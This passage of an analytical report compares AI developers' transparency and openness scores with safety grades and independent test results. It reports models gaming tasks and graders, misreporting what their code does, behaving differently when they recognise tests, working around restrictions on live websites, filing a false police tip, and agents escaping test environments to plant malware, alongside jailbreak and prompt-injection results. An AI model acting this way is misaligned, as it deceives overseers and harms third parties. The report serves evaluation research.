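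There is no obvious reason why the two rankings should agree. To resist prompt injection, a model must tell its user's instructions apart from a stranger's. A model can do that perfectly and still cheat on the task its user gave it.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows the same split. It was one of the two models whose safeguards withstood every attack in FAR.AI's tests. Yet the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, caught the model cheating on software tasks more often than any other public model it had tested in the same environment. A researcher would therefore count GPT-5.6 Sol among the safest models using FAR.AI's ranking, but among the least safe using METR's.

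Two tests of the same kind of behaviour can also disagree. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tie at 4.1% on Gray Swan's cheating benchmark. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that on an unfinished benchmark from Goodhart Labs, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when AISI gave five frontier models a set of cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most wouldn't admit it when asked. Cheating rates depend heavily on the tasks, so rates from different tests don't belong in the same table.

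Anyone who wants to correlate a transparency score with safety should choose the safety test before looking at the results. Several of the available rankings conflict, so an analyst who chose afterwards could probably find one to support either answer.

### How capability can create a false link

More capable models tend to score higher on most tests, including some with "safety" in their names. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues compared safety benchmarks with general capability. They chose the title because developers could present ordinary capability gains as progress on safety. They scored the capability of dozens of models using the component that best summarized the models' results on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning.

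Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat popular misconceptions, had a correlation of around 0.8 with capability. The correlation was about as high for ETHICS, a test of moral judgement. Both tests reward knowledge and comprehension. More capable models did worse on other benchmarks, including a test of hazardous knowledge, of which a safe model is supposed to have little. Ren and colleagues concluded that researchers should report how strongly new safety benchmarks correlate with capability, and should prefer those with a weak correlation.

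These figures are out of date because they describe models from 2024 and earlier. Artificial Analysis makes a similar comparison for 2026 by plotting its Safety Index against its measure of intelligence. It also plots the refusal rate, which helps show whether smarter models refuse more harmful requests or merely wrongly refuse fewer harmless ones.

Capability could also produce a correlation between a transparency score and a safety test, if well-funded developers do better on both. Suppose capability correlates at 0.6 with transparency and at 0.7 with the safety test. If capability is the only connection between the two, they will correlate at 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. In a large enough sample, this correlation would look like solid evidence that transparent companies make safer models.

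A partial correlation removes the part that capability explains. If *T* stands for transparency, *S* for safety and *C* for capability, then

$$r_{TS\cdot C}=\frac{r_{TS}-r_{TC}\,r_{SC}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{TC}^2)(1-r_{SC}^2)}}$$

In the invented example, an observed correlation of 0.5 between transparency and safety would shrink to about 0.14, and one of 0.42 would shrink to zero.

Correcting for capability isn't always appropriate. A customer choosing between two suppliers may not care whether a model refuses dangerous requests because its developer worked on safety or because the model is better at recognising them. The uncorrected correlation is the relevant one for that customer. A customer who already knows each model's capability needs the partial correlation, which indicates whether the transparency score adds any information about safety.

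Capability can also hide a real link, because a weak model that can't help with a weapon may look safer than a strong one that usually refuses. Greater capability could either raise or lower cheating rates, since a stronger agent can find more shortcuts but needs them less because it can more often finish the task honestly. Google's results suggest that newer models can cheat much less. Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs, compared with 62.8% for the earlier Gemini 3.8 Flash. The results don't show how much of the difference comes from capability and how much from training against cheating.

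### Models that recognize tests

A behavioural test is useful only if a model behaves in the test roughly as it would in use. Models increasingly notice that they might be in a test. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2. In 96% of cases, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model pursues the goals its developers intended.

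That figure doesn't show whether recognising a test changes the model's behaviour. To find that out, researchers have to vary whether the model believes it is being tested. Peralice did this in an environment that gives an agent a tempting opportunity to cheat, by adding one line to the start of the prompt: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." With the line added, Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%.

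The experiment covered one environment over a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative, but it shows how test awareness could distort a ranking. The two models were 23 points apart without the extra line and 46 points apart with it. If testing improved every model's behaviour equally, the measured rates of misbehaviour would be too low, but the ranking might still be correct. If only some models react, the ranking can also change in favour of those that recognize the test.

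Peralice also found that some of Fable 5.2's runs only appeared honest. The model had described its solutions with slightly different numbers from those in its code, which hid what the code did. Peralice at first assumed the automated grader was wrong to flag these runs. In further checks, Fable 5.2 lied, overclaimed and exploited weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5, and the large improvement was limited to the kind of trap that a model can easily recognize.

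Test awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in similar situations in real use. In these situations, an agent met a warning, restriction or obstacle partway through a long task. All six models made the right decision less often in the evaluations than in real use. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was testing. One possible explanation is that a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of skill will ignore a warning to finish the task.

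Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Telling the agent only that it was in an evaluation produced no significant change. Its success rate rose substantially when they told it the true objective and fell substantially when they told it a false one. This fits peralice's result better than it first appears, because peralice's extra line was used to tell Fable 5.2 both that it was in a benchmark and that the benchmark measured behaviour.

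Researchers usually detect test awareness by reading a model's written reasoning, but this method is becoming less reliable. AISI found that recent models solve more hard problems without visible reasoning and are better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. A future model that mentions tests less often than Mythos 5.2 may be less aware of being tested, or may only be writing down less of its reasoning.

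### Why incident counts mislead

Tests can misrepresent how models behave in use. Counting real incidents is an alternative, but the public learns of most incidents only if the developer looks for them and publishes what it finds.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most of the cases, Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic described the impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. In one case from July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable", according to Fortune.

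On a list of incidents by company, this report counts against Anthropic. A competitor whose models did the same things, but which never searched its records, would have a clean entry. The number of published incidents is the product of three quantities:

$$\text{published} = \text{actual incidents} \times \text{share detected} \times \text{share of those published}$$

Suppose one developer has 10 incidents, detects 8 and publishes all 8, while another has 40, detects 4 and publishes 2. The second has four times as many incidents but publishes a quarter as many.

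This bias is particularly damaging for a study of transparency, because two of the three quantities are forms of transparency or depend on similar habits. A company that began to publish its incidents could gain points on the Foundation Model Transparency Index and look more dangerous in the same month, even though its models hadn't changed. If a study measured safety by incident counts and found that companies with higher transparency scores were less safe, the result might show only that those companies disclose more of their incidents.

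Careful testing also adds to the incident count, because many of the incidents of 2026 happened during evaluations. Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*, reports that AISI and OpenAI disclosed escapes from tests on the same day in August, including one in which an agent faked identities to plant malware. AISI had given its agents internet access to imitate the tools a real attacker would have. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its riskiest cyber evaluations, tightened the agents' internet access and began to monitor runs in real time. Better monitoring could increase the number of incidents AISI detects even as the tighter controls reduce the number that occur.

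Counting incidents that outsiders discover relies less on a developer's candour. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity benchmark and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, five days before OpenAI confirmed its involvement. But such a count would include only incidents that a victim noticed and traced to an AI model. It could miss cases like Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police, who had marked it as spam.

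## Company transparency scores compared with safety grades and test results

Seven of the companies that FMTI scored in 2025 received safety grades in the same month from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Outside organizations have also tested some of the same companies' models. This section uses these results to check whether companies that disclose more also get better safety grades and build better-behaved models. The correlations were calculated for this report from published scores, not taken from a published study, and most cover only four to eight companies.

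### How the AI Safety Index works

The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) graded eight companies. The institute chose them mainly for having a model in the top ten on LMArena, a leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two answers. Its staff collected evidence from company documents, research papers, news reports and outside benchmarks. They also sent each company a survey on subjects that companies rarely discuss in public, such as whistleblowing policies, and five answered.

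Eight academics and policy experts then reviewed the evidence, which covered 35 indicators in six domains:

| Domain | Indicators | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, by the company and by outsiders |
| Current Harms | 7 | Results on safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarks, and protection against retraining that removes safeguards |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | Published plans for managing severe risks |
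| Existential Safety | 4 | Strategy and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities |
| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Legal structure and whistleblowing |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Disclosure, voluntary commitments and positions on regulation |

Unlike FMTI's scorers, the institute's reviewers give each company a letter grade for a whole domain and decide for themselves how much each indicator matters. The institute converts the letters to numbers (4.0 for an A, 3.0 for a B, down to 0 for an F), averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores.

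The summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) added Mistral and two Current Harms indicators, one on serious incidents and one on military use. Six of its seven reviewers had also graded the winter edition.

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Current Harms, winter / summer | Information Sharing, winter / summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) | C+ / B− | A− / B+ |
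| OpenAI | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) | C− / C | B / B− |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.08) | C (2.01) | C / C | C / B− |
| xAI | D (1.17) | F (0.65) | F / F | C / D |
| Z.ai | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) | D / C− | C− / D |
| Meta | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) | D+ / D− | D− / D+ |
| DeepSeek | D (1.02) | F (0.47) | D+ / D− | C− / D− |
| Alibaba | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) | D+ / C− | D+ / D |
| Mistral | – | F (0.33) | – / F | – / D− |

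(The summer report's text and its table disagree about OpenAI's letter grade. The table has C, and the text has C+.)

No company has earned better than a C+ overall in either edition. xAI's grades fell in every domain except the two where it already had an F. It also failed to return the survey, for the first time since the index began.

### Scores and grades for the same seven companies

The table below ranks the seven companies that have both an FMTI score and a winter 2025 grade.

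| Company | FMTI 2025 | Rank | Safety grade | Rank | *d* | *d*² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | 1 | 2.67 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Google | 41 | 2 | 2.08 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 | 2.31 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 4 | 1.02 | 6 | −2 | 4 |
| Meta | 31 | 5 | 1.10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba | 26 | 6 | 0.98 | 7 | −1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 7 | 1.17 | 4 | 3 | 9 |

The squared differences add up to 16, so

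$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 16}{7 \times 48} \approx 0.71$$

This correlation is fairly strong, but with seven companies it would have to reach 0.79 to be significant at the 5% level. Random rankings would agree or disagree at least this strongly about 9% of the time.

Most of the agreement comes from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which are the top three companies in both rankings. Two random rankings of seven companies would have the same top three, in any order, one time in 35. Among the other four companies the correlation is −0.4, but their safety grades are so close that their order means little. xAI is fourth with a safety grade of 1.17. If its grade had been 0.97, it would have been last and ρ for all seven companies would have been 0.93.

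With the summer 2026 grades, ρ for the same seven companies is 0.75. Adding Mistral, which is near the bottom of both rankings, raises it to 0.79, which is significant because the threshold for eight companies is only about 0.74. The summer result provides little independent confirmation, since it uses the same FMTI scores and mostly the same companies and reviewers.

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI also make the most capable models, so capability could explain much of the agreement.

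### How much of the agreement is built in

Some agreement is inevitable because the safety index also rewards disclosure. Ten of its 35 indicators are in the Information Sharing domain, although that domain counts for only a sixth of the overall grade. Disclosure matters in other domains too. Reviewers judge a company's risk assessments largely from what it has published about them, so a company that tests thoroughly but publishes nothing will probably get a poor grade. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice and has to assume companies' official reports are truthful.

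Removing the Information Sharing domain does not weaken the correlation, as it should if that domain were responsible for it. Without the domain, ρ is 0.71 or 0.79, depending on whether Alibaba or DeepSeek comes last, which can't be determined from the rounded grades. Information Sharing alone correlates with FMTI at only 0.63, lower than Risk Assessment (0.73) or Safety Frameworks (0.76).

One reason is that the institute and the FMTI team reward different kinds of openness. Half of the Information Sharing indicators concern voluntary commitments and cooperation, including whether the company returned the institute's survey. In 2025, xAI returned the survey and got a C for Information Sharing. Meta didn't return it and got a D−, although its FMTI score is more than twice xAI's.

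The Current Harms domain probably depends least on disclosure, because four of its seven winter indicators are results on benchmarks that outsiders designed. Its correlation with FMTI is 0.96. The two rankings are identical except that Meta and Alibaba swap places, and random rankings would agree or disagree this strongly only about three times in a thousand. The summer edition gives only letter grades for this domain, and their correlation with FMTI for the same seven companies is 0.87.

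That is better evidence of a link than the overall grades provide, but Current Harms measures more than how models behave. It also covers company practices that matter but don't affect whether a model helps someone plan a crime. Reviewers gave Chinese companies credit for watermarks that Chinese law requires, and praised Google's watermarks too. Anthropic lost credit because it had begun to train on users' conversations by default.

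The benchmark results themselves show a weaker link. In the evidence for its winter edition, the Future of Life Institute (2025) lists scores on HELM Safety, the set of five tests that Kaiyom and colleagues introduced, for six of the seven companies:

| Company | Model tested | Average of five tests | HarmBench only |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
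| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Meta | Llama 4 Maverick | 0.91 | 0.66 |
| DeepSeek | R1 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| xAI | Grok-4 | 0.84 | 0.40 |

These models closely match the ones FMTI assessed, which were also Gemini 2.5, Llama 4 and R1, plus slightly older models from the other three companies. FMTI scores have a correlation of 0.77 with the models' average test scores (unrounded, to separate Google from Meta) and 0.60 with their HarmBench scores alone. With only six companies, a correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant. HarmBench accounts for most of the differences between the models, since all six scored at least 0.92 on each of the other four tests.

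The table below divides FMTI's 100 indicators into two groups, which helps explain the correlations. One group contains the 22 safety-related indicators for which Wan and colleagues give company results, and the other contains the remaining 78.

| Safety measure (2025) | Companies | ρ with FMTI total | ρ with the 22 safety-related indicators | ρ with the other 78 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall safety grade | 7 | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.07 |
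| Current Harms grade | 7 | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| HELM Safety average | 6 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.21 |

The overall grade and the HELM results both correlate closely with safety disclosure but little or not at all with the rest of FMTI, as one would expect if the total FMTI score tracks safety mainly because it includes safety items. This contrast depends heavily on OpenAI and DeepSeek. OpenAI discloses a lot about safety and little about anything else, DeepSeek does the opposite, and OpenAI does much better than DeepSeek on both safety measures.

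Current Harms doesn't fit this explanation, because it correlates about equally with both groups of indicators. The exact figures are unreliable with so few companies, but they suggest that FMTI's safety-related indicators are a better clue to safety than its total score.

### Objections to the expert grades

The grades are a questionable measure of safety. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) cautions that they don't certify how safely individual models perform in use, because they combine technical risk assessment with governance and transparency. A company could raise its grade by publishing a better whistleblowing policy without changing its model.

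Outsiders also can't tell how much the reviewers agreed, because the institute keeps individual grades confidential. But FMTI's team published how often its two scorers agreed.

Two of the indicators are whether the company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed the institute's October 2025 statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe. A company could decline to sign because it disagrees with the policy, and its refusal would then reveal little about the safety of its current models.

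One reviewer warned in the winter edition that benchmarks are narrow and sometimes gamed. Another said in the summer edition that the Current Harms domain doesn't fully represent current harm.

The Future of Life Institute responds to some of these concerns in its account of its methods. It says it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and that they grade companies against absolute standards instead of ranking them. It briefs reviewers on Chinese regulation so that they don't judge Chinese companies by American and European disclosure habits. It accepts that reviewers' backgrounds influence their judgement, and that letting them weigh the evidence as they see fit makes the grades less consistent. It describes benchmark results as a minimum standard and plans to cover more harms that are hard to measure.

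These answers are reasonable, but they don't remove the dependence on what companies publish. Tests that outsiders run on the models are a better check in that respect.

### Transparency scores beside tests of newer models

Gray Swan's cheating benchmark and FAR.AI's tests of safeguards both cover models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (now called SpaceXAI). The cheating rates below for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon come from Gray Swan, and those for Claude Fable 5.2 and Grok 4.7 come from a Ukrainian news report on the same tests, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). The last column gives FAR.AI's estimates.

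| Company | FMTI 2025 | Cheating rate (Gray Swan) | Cost of a reliable attack (FAR.AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 46 | Claude Fable 5.2: 4.1% | Claude Fable 5: over $14,000 |
| Google | 41 | Gemini 4 Neon: 8.0% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: under $300 |
| OpenAI | 35 | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.8% | GPT-5.6 Sol: over $14,000 |
| xAI | 14 | Grok 4.7: 50.9% | Grok 4.5: $58 |

xAI comes last in all three columns. The other three companies don't line up. Google is second on FMTI but third on both tests, while OpenAI is third on FMTI and first or joint first on the tests. The correlation with FMTI is 0.4 for cheating and 0.63 for safeguards. Without xAI, the correlations fall to −0.5 and 0. With only four companies, these numbers mostly show how much depends on xAI.

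FMTI's safety-related indicators again track the cheating rates more closely than the total score does. OpenAI scores 17 points on these indicators, Anthropic 16, Google 11 and xAI 2, which matches the order of their cheating rates. A random ranking of the four companies would produce that order one time in 24.

The gap between xAI and the leaders is large. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, the cheapest reliable attack on Grok 4.5 cost an estimated $24 and worked on requests for help with cyberattacks. Some attacks used components that anyone could find on public forums in about fifteen minutes.

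Rohin Shah, who directs AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told WIRED that the FAR.AI results aren't a comprehensive assessment of Gemini because jailbreaks vary in severity. His objection is fair, since the test reduces safeguards to a single price. But Google also did worse than OpenAI in Gray Swan's separate tests of misuse. Attacks on Gemini 4 Neon succeeded on the first attempt 5.7% of the time for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons, compared with 1.4% and 2.9% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

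FMTI gives each company one score, but cheating rates vary among a company's models, so a company can also look safe or unsafe depending on which model the analyst picks. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated in 18.6% of runs, and its earlier Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%. If Flash represented Google in the table, Google would have the highest cheating rate and the correlation with FMTI would drop from 0.4 to 0.

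The comparison is also weakened by timing, because FMTI assessed models from 2025 and the tests in the table used models from 2026. A 2025 score is informative about a 2026 model only if the company's practices stay similar from one generation to the next. They may not, since Meta's and IBM's FMTI scores each changed by about 30 points in a single year.

### Tests that give a different order

The UK's AI Security Institute tested five models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks and found that Anthropic's cheated less often than OpenAI's. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives rates of 7.8% and 9.1% for two Anthropic models and 11.4% to 14.1% for three OpenAI models. Anthropic also ranks above OpenAI in FMTI, but below it in Gray Swan's results. The institute and Gray Swan tested different models on different tasks, so neither result refutes the other.

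Anthropic also did best on a third cheating test. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek multi-step tasks with tempting shortcuts, such as skipping a check or tampering with the code that evaluates the work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cheated least, at 0%, and DeepSeek-R1-Zero cheated most, at 13.9%. Anthropic has the highest FMTI score of the four companies and DeepSeek the lowest, so the two extremes fit a link between transparency and safety. However, R1-Zero is a different model from the R1 that FMTI assessed, and Thaman found that cheating varied sharply with the style of post-training. Two models from one company can therefore behave quite differently under the same disclosure practices.

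A low cheating rate on one test doesn't guarantee a low rate on another, even for Anthropic, the company with the best safety grades. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes a test in which METR saw Claude Opus 4.6 try to cheat in about 80% of attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. The model tried elaborate ways to steal the grading criteria from the testing software.

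Results from security companies' own tests also differ from the transparency rankings. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) measured how often attacks over several turns of conversation succeeded against closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite had the lowest attack success rate, at 7.89%. Amazon was in the middle of the transparency ranking, with an FMTI score of 39, below Anthropic and Google and above OpenAI.

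xAI doesn't always come last either. On F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*, Grok 4.7 is third for security with a score of 93.31, behind two Claude models at 98.00 and 94.61. FAR.AI tested the earlier Grok 4.5, so xAI may have improved its safeguards in between, or the F5 test may be easier to pass. In either case, xAI's last place in the four-company comparison is less secure than it looks.

### IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs

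The three companies with the highest FMTI scores, IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), are missing from most of these comparisons, including the AI Safety Index, FAR.AI's first leaderboard and Thaman's benchmark. The institute selects companies mainly by their models' capabilities, and testers generally focus on the best-known models.

The seven companies in the main comparison scored between 14 and 46 on FMTI, so a correlation among them shows only whether more open companies get better safety grades among those that disclose less than half of the information FMTI covers. It can't show whether a score of 95 is a better sign of safety than a score of 46.

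Including the three missing companies could greatly change the result. If the institute had graded them too, and they had taken the top three places in the same order as on FMTI, the correlation for all ten companies would be 0.90. If they had taken the bottom three places, still in that order, it would be −0.37.

The available behavioural results for these companies don't show which is more likely. IBM's ATTAQ scores and AI21 Labs' risk tests are the companies' own, and they don't show how a competitor would have done on the same questions. Writer published no such results when it released Palmyra X5. A company's own tests are also a poor substitute for independent ones, since the purpose is to check disclosure against evidence the company didn't select.

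Independent testers could fill much of this gap without the companies' help. IBM and AI21 Labs publish their weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run Granite and Jamba through the same tests as the better-known models. Writer's Palmyra X5 is closed, so testers would need API access.

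## Openness scores compared with how the models behave

Openness scores are easier to match with test results than company-wide transparency scores because they belong to individual models, but few models have both an openness score and test results. The top fourteen entries in Artificial Analysis' Openness Index all score 89 and come from three research groups: Ai2, the Swiss AI Initiative and the Institute of Foundation Models. None of them has a score on the firm's current Intelligence Index, and safety testers also tend to focus on more capable models. The fifteenth entry, Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, is both very open and recently tested.

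### Nemotron 3.5 Super VL

Nvidia released Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in October 2026. The model has 120 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active at any moment, according to gen-ai.news' *NVIDIA Releases Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, a 120B Open Multimodal Agent Model* (2026). It earned 15 of 18 points for openness, a score of 83. Nvidia received full points for the weights, their licence, the methods and the code. It lost three points because it shared only part of the training data and requires commercial users of that data to credit the source.

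In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, Nemotron was the easiest of 24 models to break, with 11.4% of attempts succeeding. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest, at 0.3%. OpenAI's closed models are at the opposite end of the Openness Index from Nemotron, with o3 and GPT-5 nano both scoring 6.

Nemotron also did badly against prompt injection. Faisal's figure of 94.3% probably means that attackers succeeded in that share of test cases when given 15 attempts at each. If the attempts were independent, the success rate would be about 17% per attempt, which is roughly consistent with the 11.4% rate against Nemotron in the November contest. At 11.4%, 15 independent attempts would succeed at least once 84% of the time, compared with 4% at GPT-6.1 Terra's rate of 0.3%.

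This weakness matters because NVIDIA (2026) presents the model as a basis for always-on agents, whose tasks can include reading a document and checking information across several sources. Such documents can contain prompt injections. More capable models are vulnerable too. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes a contest in which 464 people made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models, trying to hijack an agent without its user noticing. They succeeded against every model at least once.

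### Cheating and harmful requests

One very open model with weak defences doesn't establish a pattern, but Whitehead (2026) reported in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* that open models fared worst in Gray Swan's tests. The cheating results partly support this. The four open-weights models cheated in 16.6% to 44.1% of runs, and the seven models that cheated least were all closed.

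But the two models that cheated most, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, are also closed. The best of the open-weights models also cheated less than Google's closed Gemini 4 Hydrogen, at 18.6%. Closed models are therefore at both ends of the ranking, so knowing that a model is closed does little to help predict its rank. InternetUA names Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot as developers of open models that did poorly. Faisal gives only the range for the four, so we can't tell whether Nvidia's model, probably the most open of them, cheated more or less than the others.

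A larger test shows how much open-weights models differ from one another. Arena, the company behind the LMArena leaderboard, tested 15 of them in December 2026. *Arena首份智能体安全榜* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, describes the method. Arena searched 180,000 real conversations and picked out 735 requests for help with cyberattacks, fraud or invasions of privacy. It gave each request to each model five times, in a sandbox without internet access, and had other models judge whether the tested model had helped.

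The agents complied in about 15% of runs on average. Inkling 2 Small, from the American company Thinking Machines, had the lowest rate at 3.6%, followed by Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at 8.4%. MiniMax M3.1 Flash had the highest at 44.2%, about twelve times the rate of Inkling 2 Small, even though anyone can download all three models.

Asking repeatedly helped the attacker, though by less than independent attempts would. MiniMax M3.1 Flash complied at least once in five runs on 68.3% of the requests. If each run had had a separate 44.2% chance, the figure would have been

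$$1-(1-0.442)^5\approx 0.95$$

The model must therefore have refused some requests consistently and granted others consistently.

An agent's first step strongly predicted whether it would comply. Agents that started by using a tool complied 26.9% of the time, compared with 2.1% for those that started with text. In 29.5% of cases, the agent took some action before refusing. Grading only the final message would have counted those cases as safe.

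Ubicloud, a cloud company, found a similar problem when it compared Claude Opus 4.8 with three open-weights models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Nemotron 3 Ultra. Claude did better on standard benchmarks, and its defences held up much better against automated attackers that adapted to its answers. Part of the gap came from cases where a model's final answer refused or stayed on task but its written reasoning contained the secret or forbidden content. Anyone running an open-weights model can read all of its reasoning, while the provider of a closed model can withhold some of it. Testers may therefore find more failures in open models partly because they can read more of the reasoning.

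Arena's results can't yet show whether the more open of the 15 models behave better. None of the three models named above is among the top fifteen on the Openness Index, so none scores above Nemotron's 83. Arena describes its leaderboard as a preview and plans to test closed models the same way.

### Fully open models

Publishing a model's data and code as well as its weights lets outsiders examine how the developer made it and try to repeat the process. Any link between publishing this extra material and safer behaviour should be easiest to see among models with public weights, because testers can run them all under the same conditions, without differences between vendors' filters affecting the results.

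The earliest result goes against the idea that more open models are safer. In late 2024, MLCommons graded fifteen systems on the first version of its AILuminate benchmark. Ai2's Olmo 7B was the only one graded "Poor" and the only one whose developer had published its full training data. Google's Gemma 2 9B, which is similar in size and has public weights but private training data, was graded "Very Good". A "Poor" system gives unsafe answers more than three times as often as the benchmark's reference system, and a "Very Good" one less than half as often, so Olmo must have given unsafe answers more than six times as often as Gemma.

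Ai2 has since replaced that version of Olmo with newer ones that score much better on what appear to be Ai2's own tests. Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists these scores from December 2025 on its page *Safety on Safety Evaluation Suite*. Higher is safer, and all the models have 7 or 8 billion parameters.

| Model | Developer | Full training data public | Openness Index | Safety score |
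|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 7B | Ai2 | Yes | 89 | 0.911 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | Ai2 | Yes | 89 | 0.876 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Alibaba | No | – | 0.784 |
| Qwen 3 VL 8B | Alibaba | No | – | 0.777 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | IBM | No | – | 0.743 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Alibaba | No | – | 0.734 |
| Apertus 8B | Swiss AI Initiative | Yes | 89 | 0.711 |

The three fully open models average 0.83 and the other four 0.76, but this difference comes entirely from Olmo. Apertus, which is just as open, ranks last. If openness had no bearing on safety, three models picked at random from these seven would rank at least as well as the fully open ones 31% of the time. Two models with identical openness scores differ by 0.2, which suggests that how a developer trains its model to respond matters more than how much it publishes.

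The table also compares IBM's Granite with a competitor, which is rare. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B scores slightly higher than Granite 3.3 8B, although IBM has 95 points for transparency and Alibaba has 26.

Olmo's "Poor" grade is consistent with its later scores because they cover different generations of the model and are calculated differently. AILuminate grades a system against two of the safest small open-weights models, so a system can do badly even if most of its answers are safe. A system that gave unsafe answers 9% of the time would be graded "Poor" if the reference rate was below 3%. The same system would score 0.91 on a scale from 0 to 1 that measured its share of safe answers.

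The two tests also differ in who chose the questions. MLCommons is independent of Ai2. Ai2 knew which benchmarks its own suite would include and could check its model's progress on them throughout development, an advantage the developers of Qwen and Apertus lacked. An independent test of the latest Olmo and Apertus models alongside other small models would be better evidence than either result.

Cheating tests don't settle the question for these models either. AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* shows zeros for the two Olmo 3 Think models and an earlier Nemotron, but also for several models with private training data, including versions of Qwen, GLM and Ministral. These results therefore can't separate the fully open models from the rest. Some of the models that got zero may also have been too weak to find the loopholes.

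Artificial Analysis is well placed to make a proper comparison because it publishes both an openness score and a safety score, but its launch article for the Safety Index doesn't plot one against the other.

### Model size

Open models are often smaller than the closed models that testers compare them with, so size could explain some of the apparent effect of openness. AILuminate's first results allow a rough check, because MLCommons generally tested a large and a small system from each developer.

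| Developer | Larger system | Grade | Smaller system | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Very Good | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Very Good |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | Good | GPT-4o mini | Good |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 405B | Good | Llama 3.1 8B | Good |
| Mistral | Mistral Large | Fair | Ministral 8B | Fair |
| Microsoft | Phi 3.5 MoE | Very Good | Phi 3.5 Mini | Good |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Good | Gemma 2 9B | Very Good |

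Four of the six pairs tie. The larger system did better in one of the other two, and in the other the smaller Gemma did better than Gemini, even though Gemma is open and Gemini is closed. Llama 3.1 405B got the same grade as a Llama model with about one-fiftieth as many parameters. The grades are coarse enough to hide modest differences, but size alone does not explain Olmo's "Poor" grade well.

These 2024 results cover plain requests in a single message. Size may matter more when an attacker adapts, or when an agent has to tell which instructions come from its user. Nemotron's 12 billion active parameters could therefore explain some of its trouble with prompt injection. A fair test would compare Nemotron with a closed model of similar ability, but GPT-6.1 Terra was the hardest model in the contest to break.

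### Missing filters

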